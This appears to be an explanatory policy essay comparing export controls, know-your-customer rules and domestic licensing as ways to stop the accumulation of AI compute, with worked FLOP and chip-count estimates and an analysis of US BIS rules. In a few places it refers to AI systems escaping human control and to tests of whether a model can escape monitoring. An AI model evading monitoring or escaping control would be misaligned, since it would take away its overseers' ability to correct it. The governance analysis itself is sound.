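# Export controls compared with know-your-customer rules and domestic licensing for preventing the accumulation of AI compute

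## Background on AI chips and the three kinds of control

Export controls, know-your-customer rules and domestic licensing are legal tools that governments can use to limit who controls large amounts of computing power ("compute") for artificial intelligence (AI). An export control forbids sending listed goods abroad, or to named users, without government permission. A know-your-customer (KYC) rule requires a company that sells or rents out compute to identify its customers. Domestic licensing requires actors within a country to get the government's permission before they own chips, build a data center or train a model. Accumulation means one actor gaining control of enough compute, owned or rented, to pass a stated danger threshold.

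*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) argues that export controls are "one of the few tools capable of preemptively stopping dangerous compute accumulation" because they work at the border. It contrasts them with know-your-customer rules and licensing, which it classes as internal governance. The reasoning is that a government that keeps the chips out doesn't have to police how anyone uses them.

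Six of the eight authors list no institution. Joep Meindertsma is from PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI. Farhan Shafiq of Think Safe AI led the project for AI Safety Camp, the research program that brought the team together. They propose a "Compute Pause Button", a set of laws, records and hardware devices that would stop anyone in the world from training a model with more than an agreed amount of compute. They cite a forecast that the leading AI companies could cross critical danger thresholds as early as 2027 or 2028. *Building the Pause Button*, a PauseAI web page by the same camp team, describes the goal as an international ban on creating superintelligent AI.

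Al Ramiah and colleagues make the claim about the border in a single sentence at the end of their discussion of export controls. It does not fit well with other parts of the paper. Earlier, they list KYC and licensing alongside chip export restrictions as mechanisms that prevent violations upfront, and under their KYC scheme, cloud companies would turn away unverified users who ask for too much compute. They also do not expect export controls to be enough on their own. They compare their technical, tracking and regulatory measures to the legs of a tripod, which falls if one is missing.

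The proposed export controls also differ from any now in force. An international council, perhaps under the G7 or the United Nations, would set the technical limits and sort buyers into classes. National agencies would license each sale and cap how many chips each buyer may have.

### Chips, training and data centers

A chip is a group of electronic circuits on a piece of semiconductor, usually silicon. AI chips are specialized for training or running AI models, which is largely arithmetic that a processor can do in parallel, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, an explainer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). The best known are the American company Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), which descend from chips for rendering computer graphics. Nvidia's H100 cost about $34,000 on its release in 2022, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, a primer from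 the research institute Epoch AI. At full load, one such chip needs roughly a kilowatt of electricity, comparable to a microwave oven.

Engineers count a chip's work in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as one addition or multiplication. They measure the speed of a chip or cluster in FLOP per second and the size of a training run in total FLOP. Since chips differ widely in speed, analysts often convert a mix of chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same compute. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts world capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, having grown 3.3 times a year since 2022.

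Developers train a model by passing enormous amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. Training xAI's Grok 4 took around 500 trillion trillion operations. A 2024 iPad Pro would have needed about 400,000 years to do the same work, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Running a model, or inference, means using the finished weights to answer a request. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation used in training, but companies serve so many users that inference fills data centers too. Much of the hardware can do either job, so someone who buys chips to run a chatbot can later use them for training.

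No single chip could finish such a run in a useful amount of time, so developers spread the work over thousands of chips (about 100,000 H100-equivalents for Grok 4). The chips sit close together because they have to exchange intermediate results quickly. A standard Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs in a cabinet a little over two meters tall and uses more than 100 kilowatts, roughly ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Closeness is becoming less necessary. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Google DeepMind research that cut the bandwidth needed for distributed training about a hundredfold. But Epoch AI judged in November 2025 that training in one place would probably remain the norm for another two years.

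Regulators are interested in chips partly because other ingredients of AI, such as code and data, are easy to copy and therefore hard to control. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) writes that compute is different because outsiders can detect the power used by a large training run, suppliers can withhold chips, and the number of operations can serve as a measurable proxy for a model's capability. This proxy is less measurable in practice, since Ansari finds that the compute rules of the European Union and the United States have relied on self-reported figures from developers.

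### From design to rental

Nvidia designs the H100, an AI chip, but like most chip designers it leaves the manufacturing to another company. Designing a leading chip takes a year or longer and produces files that describe the circuit's physical layout. Nvidia sends these files to TSMC, which fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. Machines there print the circuit in layers onto a silicon disc 30 centimeters across, in hundreds of steps. The finest features require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands makes.

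After workers cut the disc into chips and test them, TSMC packages each working chip with high-bandwidth memory, a fast and expensive component mostly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. The package goes onto a circuit board, the board into a server, and the server into a rack.

AI chips have few large buyers. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Buyers install servers containing the chips in data centers with enough electricity and cooling. A large data center is hard to hide because its cooling equipment stands outside and is visible in satellite images.

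The owner of an AI chip is often not its user. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026), most developers of the leading models do not own the chips they use to train and run those models. They rent from a compute provider, a company that hires out processing power from its data centers. The customer can be in another country and use the chips over a network without taking possession of them, which is called remote access. Satellite images do not show who these users are, and Epoch AI acknowledges that it often does not know for sure who is using the compute in a data center once it is running.

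### What each tool does

An export control binds whoever ships the goods, whether that is the chip designer, a server maker or a reseller. The exporter needs a license for a transaction that sends a listed item across a border or later transfers it to another country or user. The government can grant the license, refuse it or attach conditions.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the US system of chip export controls. It requires licenses to export advanced chips to countries under a US arms embargo, including China. In November 2026 it extended this requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Diversion is the unauthorized transfer of chips to another user or country. The United States and several allies also control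 exports of EUV machines and high-bandwidth memory, which makes it harder for China to build its own chips. US controls can also affect factories abroad. They restricted the Chinese company Huawei's access to TSMC, so Huawei had to develop its AI chips through a separate manufacturing chain.

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules apply to sellers, especially compute providers. When a customer requests compute, usually above a set amount, the provider must verify the customer's identity, including the company's ultimate owners, and the purpose of the work. The government can also require the provider to keep records, report suspicious customers and refuse some of them. KYC rules for compute are modeled on the checks banks use to catch money laundering. A 2023 US executive order imposed identity checks on the foreign customers of American cloud companies, but President Trump revoked the order in January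 2025.

Under domestic licensing, owners, builders and developers need a license from the government for certain acts on its territory, such as buying a large number of chips, building a data center or starting a big training run. The government can refuse the license, attach conditions or withdraw it later. PauseAI proposes a strict version, in which one authority would license every company that wants to use AI chips and would hold the cryptographic keys that let the chips run.

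The word "licensing" causes confusion in this debate because it has several meanings. An export license permits a particular shipment or transfer, such as a sale to Malaysia. A domestic license governs what an American company does with chips inside the United States, which an export license doesn't cover, but it doesn't apply to sales abroad. Al Ramiah and colleagues also use the word for other things, including permits for chip factories to produce above a quota and "offline licensing", in which a chip slows down or stops after a fixed number of operations until an authority renews its allowance. Their claim most naturally refers to domestic licenses, because they contrast licensing with the border and call it internal.

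The table below follows the chip again and marks the points where each tool can act.

| Step | Who decides | Tool that can act |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | TSMC and its suppliers | Export control on machines and memory for foreign factories |
| Server assembly | Server makers | Export control, if chips or servers cross a border |
| Sale | Exporter or reseller | Export license for a foreign buyer; KYC check by the seller |
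| Installation | Data center owner | Domestic license to own chips or to build |
| Rental | Compute provider | KYC rule; since November 2026 also a US export license in some cases |
| Training run | Developer | Domestic license to train |

The entry for rental is unusual because US export controls no longer depend only on chips crossing a border. The new BIS rule requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or another restricted country, even if the chips are in a third country and never move again.

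### Rivalry and danger

Governments and campaigners want these controls for different reasons, which determine whose accumulation of compute they are trying to stop. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) divides the threats to national security into rival states, rogue actors (such as terrorist groups and small pariah states), and AI systems that escape human control.

The official motive for the American rules is rivalry with other countries. When BIS (2026) announced the remote-access rule, it cited US leadership in the technology, promoting its adoption worldwide, and keeping others from exploiting it in ways that threaten US national security. The rule is aimed at foreign accumulation of compute, so its license requirement for the five added countries excludes qualifying recipients headquartered in the US, subject to reporting, as Morrison Foerster explains.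 A government worried about China has little reason to stop an American company from building a large data center in Malaysia, as long as Chinese customers do not use it.

The second reason is that the systems themselves could be dangerous. A model that its developers cannot control would be a catastrophe whoever had trained it, so compute accumulation by a well-intentioned American company is as much a concern as accumulation by a Chinese one. This is the worry behind the Pause Button.

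The two reasons overlap. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state that loses control of its AI in a hurried race endangers every other state, so a rival's chips can be alarming for both reasons. They also think all states, including rivals, share an interest in keeping advanced chips from terrorists.

The reasons for controlling AI chips lead to different priorities for the compute already in the exporting country, which is most of the world's total. *Geopolitics of AI*, an Epoch AI paper that draws on customs records and production data, estimates that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The largest AI data center in the world is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of its capacity. These figures may reassure someone concerned about rivalry with China, but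 someone who fears the AI systems themselves has to worry about Colossus 2 first. Chips on their way there need no US export license because they are imports. To stop them at a border, Taiwan or another country along the route would have to refuse to let them leave.

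## What counts as dangerous accumulation

A law against accumulating compute has to specify which quantity it limits, because different limits restrict different actors. It could limit the number of chips an actor owns, the compute the actor controls at one time (owned or rented), or the total operations the actor uses for one training run.

Suppose a country limits each owner to 10,000 H100s, each user to 10,000 at any one time, and each training run to 10²⁶ FLOP. Each company in the table below breaks one or two of these limits.

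| Company | Chips owned | Chips commanded at once | Largest training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer that rents 40,000 H100s for 90 days | 0 | 40,000 (over) | 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP (over) |
| Developer that trains on its own 9,000 H100s for a year | 9,000 | 9,000 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP (over) |
| Compute provider that rents out all its 50,000 H100s | 50,000 (over) | 0 | None |
| Chatbot company that rents 50,000 H100s to answer users | 0 | 50,000 (over) | None |

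Ownership is the easiest of these to check, because a sale produces an invoice and a shipment. But most leading developers rent their compute, so a limit on ownership would miss them. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. It also estimates that Google DeepMind uses slightly under half of Google's compute, so ownership and use differ even within one company. The number of chips is also a poor measure, because chips keep getting faster. Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, but Epoch AI found that the compute they supplied doubled.

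Limits on how much compute someone commands usually cap its speed. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁰ operations per second as a possible limit for a cluster. The BIS rule of November 2026 sets a limit of 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP), which is speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. A speed limit can cover rented chips as well as owned ones, but only if someone adds up what a customer rents from several providers.

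Limits on training runs are set in total operations. The EU AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP to decide which models face extra duties, and the revoked US executive order of 2023 used 10²⁶ as its threshold for reporting. Neither number marks a measured point at which models become dangerous. Al Ramiah and colleagues, who favor such limits, describe compute as an indirect proxy for risk. They prefer it to tests for dangerous capabilities because tests can miss failures nobody has thought of, and because a compute limit lets governments step in early.

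The proposed limits on clusters and on training runs do not match very well. A cluster that runs at 10²⁰ operations per second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s, would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in under three days at ordinary efficiency. A developer could also stop a run just below the limit, wait a month and resume training the same model, so a per-run limit only works if it counts all the compute that went into the final model.

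### From operations to chips

The size of a training run is a simple product:

FLOP = chips × operations per second × utilization × seconds

"Operations per second" is the peak speed of one chip. Utilization is the share of that peak the chip actually achieves, which is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Nvidia rates the faster version of the H100 at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its specifications also list a figure twice as large, but that figure assumes the chip can skip half the numbers in a calculation because they are zeros, which it can't do in ordinary training.

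At 40% utilization, an H100 does about 396 trillion useful operations per second, or about 3.1 × 10²¹ in 90 days (7,776,000 seconds). Completing a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in that time therefore takes about 32,500 chips, and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 3,250.

At the H100's release price of about $34,000, the chips alone for the larger cluster would cost $1.1 billion. The cluster would draw more than 30 megawatts. The smaller one would cost about $110 million, which many companies and almost any state could afford.

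These numbers depend on the assumed training time and arithmetic precision. An actor who can wait a year instead of 90 days needs about 8,000 H100s for 10²⁶ FLOP. Training in 8-bit arithmetic, if the model tolerates the lower precision, doubles the chip's speed and halves the number of chips needed. TPP accounts for this because it multiplies speed by bit length, but a threshold in plain FLOP does not.

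### Better algorithms and fixed thresholds

The calculation above also assumes that software stands still. In fact, developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with fewer operations, which researchers call algorithmic progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They used scores from 38 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F in this way:

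C = k log F + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. A comparison of models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe gave an average k of 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

At that rate, a capability that today takes 90 days of training on 32,500 H100s will take the same time on about 5,400 in a year and 900 in two years. Those 900 chips would cost about $31 million at the H100's release price.

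The estimate is very uncertain, though. Across families of Meta models, the yearly gain ranged from none to 50-fold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an earlier estimate of about threefold. The table shows how much the choice of estimate matters.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | H100s needed now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32,500 | 32,500 | 32,500 |
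| 3 times | 32,500 | 10,800 | 3,600 |
| 6 times | 32,500 | 5,400 | 900 |
| 50 times | 32,500 | 650 | 13 |

The last row is hard to believe because it comes from one model family, Llama 3.1, whose results Ho and colleagues themselves distrust. But even a threefold gain each year would cut the number of chips needed by almost 90% in two years.

Over time, a fixed compute threshold misses increasingly capable models and covers a growing number of ordinary commercial models. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP now will take less than 10²⁵ in about 15 months. The threshold covers more commercial models because the largest training runs keep growing, by about five times a year according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that 10 notable models would be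 above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030.

The obvious remedy is to keep lowering the threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel do this regularly, using broad capability tests. The panel could adjust the threshold when a model reached a known level of performance with less compute than the previous best. They admit that nobody has settled which tests to use, and that the threshold would need a large safety margin.

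Lowering the threshold works well enough for training runs, since the new limit applies to every run that starts afterwards. It works less well for chips, because a country that imported 5,000 H100s when that number seemed harmless still has them after the limit falls to 900.

A lower limit also means monitoring many more actors. The 17.1 million H100-equivalents that Stanford HAI counted worldwide could support about 530 simultaneous runs of 32,500 chips each, or about 19,000 of 900 chips each. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that monitoring must either cover a large amount of compute from the start or expand over time.

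### Does danger take a lot of compute?

All three kinds of control assume that dangerous AI needs a lot of compute. The history of the field supports this assumption. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Epoch AI data showing that the compute used to train top models grew 1.5-billion-fold in fourteen years. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to uranium, which gave the states that secured it a way to limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

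According to the equation from Ho and colleagues, ten times the compute adds about 0.39 points of capability when developers use the same recipe, which is a little over a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Each further gain of the same size takes ten times as much compute as the last. A year of algorithmic progress adds about 0.3 points with no extra compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives GPT-5 as an example of such progress, since it beats GPT-4.5 on a range of tests although OpenAI probably trained it with less compute.

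In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said the company had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that set performance records (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). The pseudonymous LessWrong user backslashN called this really bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). The post also cites a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts at tasks.

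A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have missed most of these models, but that does not show that the best AI needs little compute. Another forum user, Vladimir Nesov, guessed in reply that Anthropic's strongest models were above the threshold. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, put the leading models at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Even a run somewhat below 10²⁶ takes tens of thousands of H100s if the developer wants to finish it in three months.

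Some researchers would prefer to measure something other than compute. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that companies pace themselves partly by pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. Anthropic would instead combine tests of a finished model's capabilities, tests of whether it can escape monitoring, and estimates of how much AI contributes to building new systems.

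Those are probably better measures of danger than compute, but an export official cannot use them because the model does not exist yet when the chips cross the border. A control applied that early has to rely on the hardware, even if it poorly predicts what someone will train on it.

#### Several sites and borrowed capabilities

Some people see distributed training, which spreads one run over several sites, as another reason to doubt compute controls. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes, so the connections between sites can be much slower. Ten sites with 3,250 H100s each could do roughly the work of one site with 32,500.

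Splitting a training run across ten data centers doesn't reduce the total computation, and may add some operations. It gets around a limit on the size of a single data center and makes satellite images less useful. A limit on the total compute that one actor commands still works, as long as the regulator knows that the ten sites are working together.

Distillation is a more serious problem because it reduces the compute an actor needs. A developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The new model gains some of the stronger model's abilities without the full cost of developing them. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported.

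The accusation does not establish how much compute the companies saved. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate of algorithmic progress because the final training run accounts for only part of the compute behind such a model. A different company, possibly in a different country, used the rest, so a limit on the distiller's chips would not cover it.

#### Running models and doing research

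Supporters of compute controls have a good reply to much of this, which is that chips are needed to run models as well as to train them. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* describes a future in which an AI system is more skilled than the most capable humans and the resources that trained it are then used to run millions of copies. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a nation's power will depend on both how capable its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them.

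In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China and argues that this advantage will matter more as AI improves. More compute would mean more AI researchers running experiments in parallel, and more AI workers in the economy and, if necessary, the military. Compute for running models already seems to be in short supply. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page summarizes a May 2026 estimate that demand for AI output was growing much faster than supply.

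*My picture of the present in AI* lists compute for experiments as one of the inputs to algorithmic progress. An actor with few chips would therefore find it harder to discover algorithms that need fewer chips, although it could still copy other people's.

Anthropic's spending shows how much compute a leading developer uses even when its individual training runs are modest. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, about nine times the price of the 32,500 H100s in the example above.

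How much compute is dangerous depends on the kind of danger. An actor that wants to replace a workforce or automate AI research needs an enormous number of chips. A terrorist who wants help with a pathogen may need only one copy of a sufficiently capable model, and anyone who steals or downloads the finished weights doesn't have to train it. The comparison with uranium is misleading here because physics sets a minimum amount of uranium for a bomb, but nobody has found a comparable minimum amount of compute for a dangerous model.

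### Five would-be accumulators

Actors get compute in different ways, so a control that stops one actor may not affect another. Five cases cover most of the possibilities.

Case A is a state with no factory that can make advanced AI chips. It may have plenty of money and electricity, but to own the 32,500 H100s in the example, it would have to import every one. Most countries are in this position. The state also writes its own laws, so a license requirement from its own government is unlikely to stop it.

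Case B is a state that makes its own chips. China is the main example, although it also uses foreign chips. Huawei's data center at Horinger runs on the company's own Ascend chips. It is far smaller than Colossus 2, but Epoch AI finds that the record size for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, Horinger, at 7% of the record, is a little over two years behind.

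Case C is a company from a restricted country that rents compute abroad, such as a Chinese developer using a data center in Malaysia. The company owns none of the chips, and they never enter China. It has accumulated nothing under the first meaning of the term, but it could use enough compute for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

Case D is a laboratory inside the exporting country, such as Anthropic or OpenAI in the United States. It can buy or rent as many chips as it can pay for without sending any of them abroad. This is the most urgent case for someone who mainly fears the AI systems themselves.

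Case E is a small group below every threshold. With 100 H100s, it could do about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 90 days, roughly 1/325 of 10²⁶. If efficiency improved sixfold every year, then in a little over three years the group could develop a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today.

The wait might be longer than that. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many algorithmic improvements help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. Davidson's invented example is a technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP but 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A group with 100 chips might therefore get less than the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for leading models. But the group might not have to wait at all if it distills a stronger model or starts from another developer's published weights.

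## The case for stopping chips at the border

Al Ramiah and colleagues give no argument for their claim about the border. To reach their conclusion, they would need something like these premises:

1. A dangerous AI system takes a large number of specialized chips.
2. The actor that wants to build the system cannot make those chips.
3. The chips must therefore cross a border, and the government on the sending side is willing to refuse them.
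4. A refusal there comes before the actor has the chips.
5. KYC rules and domestic licensing act later, or they work only where the local government wants them to.

The conclusion is that export controls are one of the few tools that can stop accumulation preemptively.

Premises 1 and 2 are empirical, and whether they hold depends on the actor. Premise 3 is inferred from premise 2 and a guess about politics. Premise 4 is almost true by definition, since a seller that still needs permission to send the chips can't have delivered them. Premise 5 compares three kinds of law, so anyone can check it by reading them.

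The first four premises hold for case A, the state with no advanced chip factory, as long as the exporting governments are willing. At least one premise fails in each of the other cases. China makes some of its own chips (case B). A Chinese developer that rents computing power in Malaysia doesn't need to bring chips into China (case C). An American laboratory is already in an exporting country (case D), and the small group needs very few chips (case E).

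The first four premises, even if true, show only that a refusal keeps the actor from owning the chips. The argument holds only if the actor also has too few chips already and cannot rent the rest abroad. BIS issued its remote-access rule in November 2026 because customers could get around the shipping restrictions by renting.

Premise 5 combines a claim about timing with a claim about jurisdiction, and the claim about jurisdiction is much better. A state that wants a dangerous AI system will not deny itself a license, and its cloud companies have to obey its laws, but the United States and Taiwan can still refuse to send it chips. The real advantage of an export control is that it doesn't need the cooperation of the government it targets. It does need a government willing to impose it, and which governments are willing changes over time.

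The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made a similar case in its January 2025 *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS argued that training the most advanced models takes large clusters of advanced chips, so controls on large quantities of chips could keep malicious actors from getting such models. It also argued that slowing the spread of the largest clusters would give people time to understand the risks of each generation of models and develop safeguards. BIS wanted the largest clusters to be in countries where it thought theft and misuse were unlikely, starting with the United States, so it did not seek to stop accumulation everywhere.

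### How a US chip control works

Suppose a Norwegian data center company that belongs to a Chinese group orders 4,000 H100s. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and a Taiwanese firm assembles the servers. The seller needs a US license even though the chips never enter the United States.

One reason to stop chips at the border is their performance. The US control list includes any chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more. The H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, more than three times the threshold.

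A slower chip, with a TPP of at least 1,600, is also on the list if its performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters) is 5.92 or more. A chip with a TPP of 2,000 and an area of 300 square millimeters has a density of about 6.7, so it would need a license. Without this test, a designer could get around the speed limit by replacing one fast chip with several small ones. The list also covers computers that contain such chips, and a lower tier with looser rules covers some weaker chips.

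Whether a chip needs a license also depends on its destination. The first controls, in October 2022, covered China and certain listed companies. In October 2023 BIS extended them to three groups of countries: D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology concerns) and D:5 (US arms embargoes). The November 2026 rule restored the license requirement for all three groups, according to Morrison Foerster, and added the five countries where BIS fears diversion. Norway is in none of these groups, so the destination alone would not trigger the requirement.

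The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires a license to export controlled chips anywhere in the world if the buyer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in a restricted country. This stops a Chinese company from avoiding the rules by ordering through a foreign subsidiary, provided the seller finds out who owns the subsidiary. Other rules restrict sales to companies on a blacklist called the Entity List and sales for military or weapons uses.

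US law applies to a shipment from Taiwan to Norway because of the foreign direct product rule. The rule can cover a product made abroad if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it comes from a factory that depends on equipment made with them. Nvidia designs its chips with American software, and TSMC makes them partly with American machines. Whether the rule applies also depends on what the seller knows about where the product is going.

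The seller therefore applies to BIS, which consults the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. The Norwegian order faces a presumption of denial, so officials will refuse the license unless the seller gives them a strong reason to grant it. Under case-by-case review, they would weigh the application without that presumption.

The Chinese group might have a better chance of getting a license if it ordered the chips for China. Since January 2026, BIS has reviewed some applications to send chips to China case by case, but it has kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centers elsewhere.

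### Who does the checking

Almost all the work of export control happens away from the border. Before shipping, the seller has to classify the chip, find out who owns the buyer, ask what the buyer will do with the chips, and apply for the license. The seller also has to keep records for five years. A customs officer can check whether a shipment matches its papers, but can't tell from the contents whether the buyer is a front for someone else.

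Nvidia has its own global trade compliance team. In November 2026, after its chief executive Jensen Huang resigned, the company set up an export control committee to oversee the team (Bonifacic, 2026, *NVIDIA Establishes Export Control Committee Following Jensen Huang Resignation*). Nvidia has a conflict of interest because it loses money whenever it refuses a customer. Its data center business earned $107.6 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026.

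Buyers fill in some of the paperwork themselves. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a company in an allied country could have received chips without a license after signing a single certificate. The company would have promised in the certificate not to pass the chips to a prohibited user, and not to rent companies from outside the allied group enough compute to train one of the most advanced models. The seller would have told the buyer with each shipment which chips the promise covered.

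In practice, an export control works much like a KYC rule. Both rely on the seller to establish who the customer is, even though the seller wants the sale. But an export license also requires a government official to review the order before delivery.

### Three ways to limit what buyers can have

An export control's design determines whether it limits accumulation at all. Between January 2025 and March 2026, the US government produced three quite different designs, and exporters used only one of them.

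#### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule required a license to send the most advanced chips anywhere in the world, then created exceptions. Companies from 18 allied countries and territories could buy them freely if they made the required promises. Restricted countries such as China stayed under their existing strict rules. All other countries, which made up most of the world, faced limits on how many they could buy.

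The smallest of these limits was 26,900,000 TPP a year for each buyer, or around 1,700 H100s at about 15,800 TPP per chip. Below it, the seller needed no license and only had to notify BIS. At 40% utilization, 1,700 H100s would take almost five years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but less than six months for one of 10²⁵.

Because the limit was annual, a buyer that used its full allowance for three years would have accumulated about 5,100 H100s. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, as Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, then after one year of progress those chips could almost do in 90 days what now takes 32,500 H100s the same time. At the older estimate of about threefold a year, they could do it after two years.

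Larger orders counted toward a national allocation for 2025 to 2027. BIS intended the allocation to let companies in these countries develop all but the most advanced models. Companies that wanted more chips could apply to become "validated end users", which could build much larger clusters if they accepted strict security measures.

Exporters had until May 15, 2025 to comply. The Trump administration scrapped the rule that month, so BIS never enforced these limits.

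#### The January 2026 rule for China

The second design, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), moved certain exports to China and Macau from a presumption of denial, which had made such sales almost impossible, to case-by-case review. It covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can exchange data with its memory, matters a great deal for running large models.

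These limits exclude Nvidia's newer chips but allow the H200, which has the same peak speed as the H100 with more and faster memory. The TPP ceiling is still more than four times the 4,800 at which the strict controls begin.

To qualify for case-by-case review, an exporter has to certify, among other things, that:

- the sale will not delay orders from American customers or use factory capacity that would otherwise supply them;
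- total exports of the chip to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of US sales of the same chip, measured in TPP;
- the chips are not for military use, and no prohibited party will have remote access to them;
- an independent American laboratory will test every shipment before it leaves.

The laboratory can test a sample instead of every chip, but must do so in the United States. The more lenient policy also covers only exports from the United States, so an H200 made in Taiwan has to pass through the United States on its way to China. The test establishes that the chip is no faster than the exporter claimed, but doesn't show who will use it.

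The 50% limit does little to prevent accumulation. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s in the United States, it could send 500,000 to China, enough for about 15 simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. The rule does not limit how many of them one company may have. Each chip model also has its own 50% limit, so exports of Nvidia's H200 do not count toward the limit for AMD's MI325X.

The export conditions make sense if the aim is to stay ahead of China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says they are meant to keep a destination country's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. They are much less useful for limiting the absolute amount of compute that one actor controls.

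#### The March 2026 draft

The third design tied the conditions for approval to the size of the buyer's cluster. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, which relays a Reuters report, describes three levels based on the number of Nvidia GB300 chips. The GB300 is about 2.5 times as fast as the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. Orders of up to 1,000 chips would have received quick approval. Medium-sized projects would have needed permission to apply, and would then have had to disclose how they used the chips and let American officials inspect the site. An organization with 200,000 or more chips in one country would have had to get assurances from its own government and invest in American AI infrastructure.

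This design came closest to treating accumulation as the problem, but its thresholds were high. A cluster of 200,000 GB300s is equivalent to about 500,000 H100s, roughly 15 times what the example run of 10²⁶ FLOP requires. A cluster of about 13,000 GB300s, just enough for that run, would have been in the middle level. Inspections at that level could have exposed a buyer who lied about a project, but nothing in the reported draft would have prevented an honest buyer from training a dangerous model.

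The draft's investment condition would not have made a large cluster any safer. Earlier licenses for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates reportedly required a dollar of investment in US infrastructure for every dollar spent at home. That roughly doubles the cost, but rich states can afford it. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft in March 2026, and an American official told Reuters that it never got past an early stage.

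| Design | Main limit | Largest purchase on easy terms | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Chips per buyer and per country | About 1,700 H100s a year outside allied countries | Scrapped before the compliance date |
| H200 rule, January 2026 | Chip performance, and China's share relative to US sales | None; every sale needs a license | In use |
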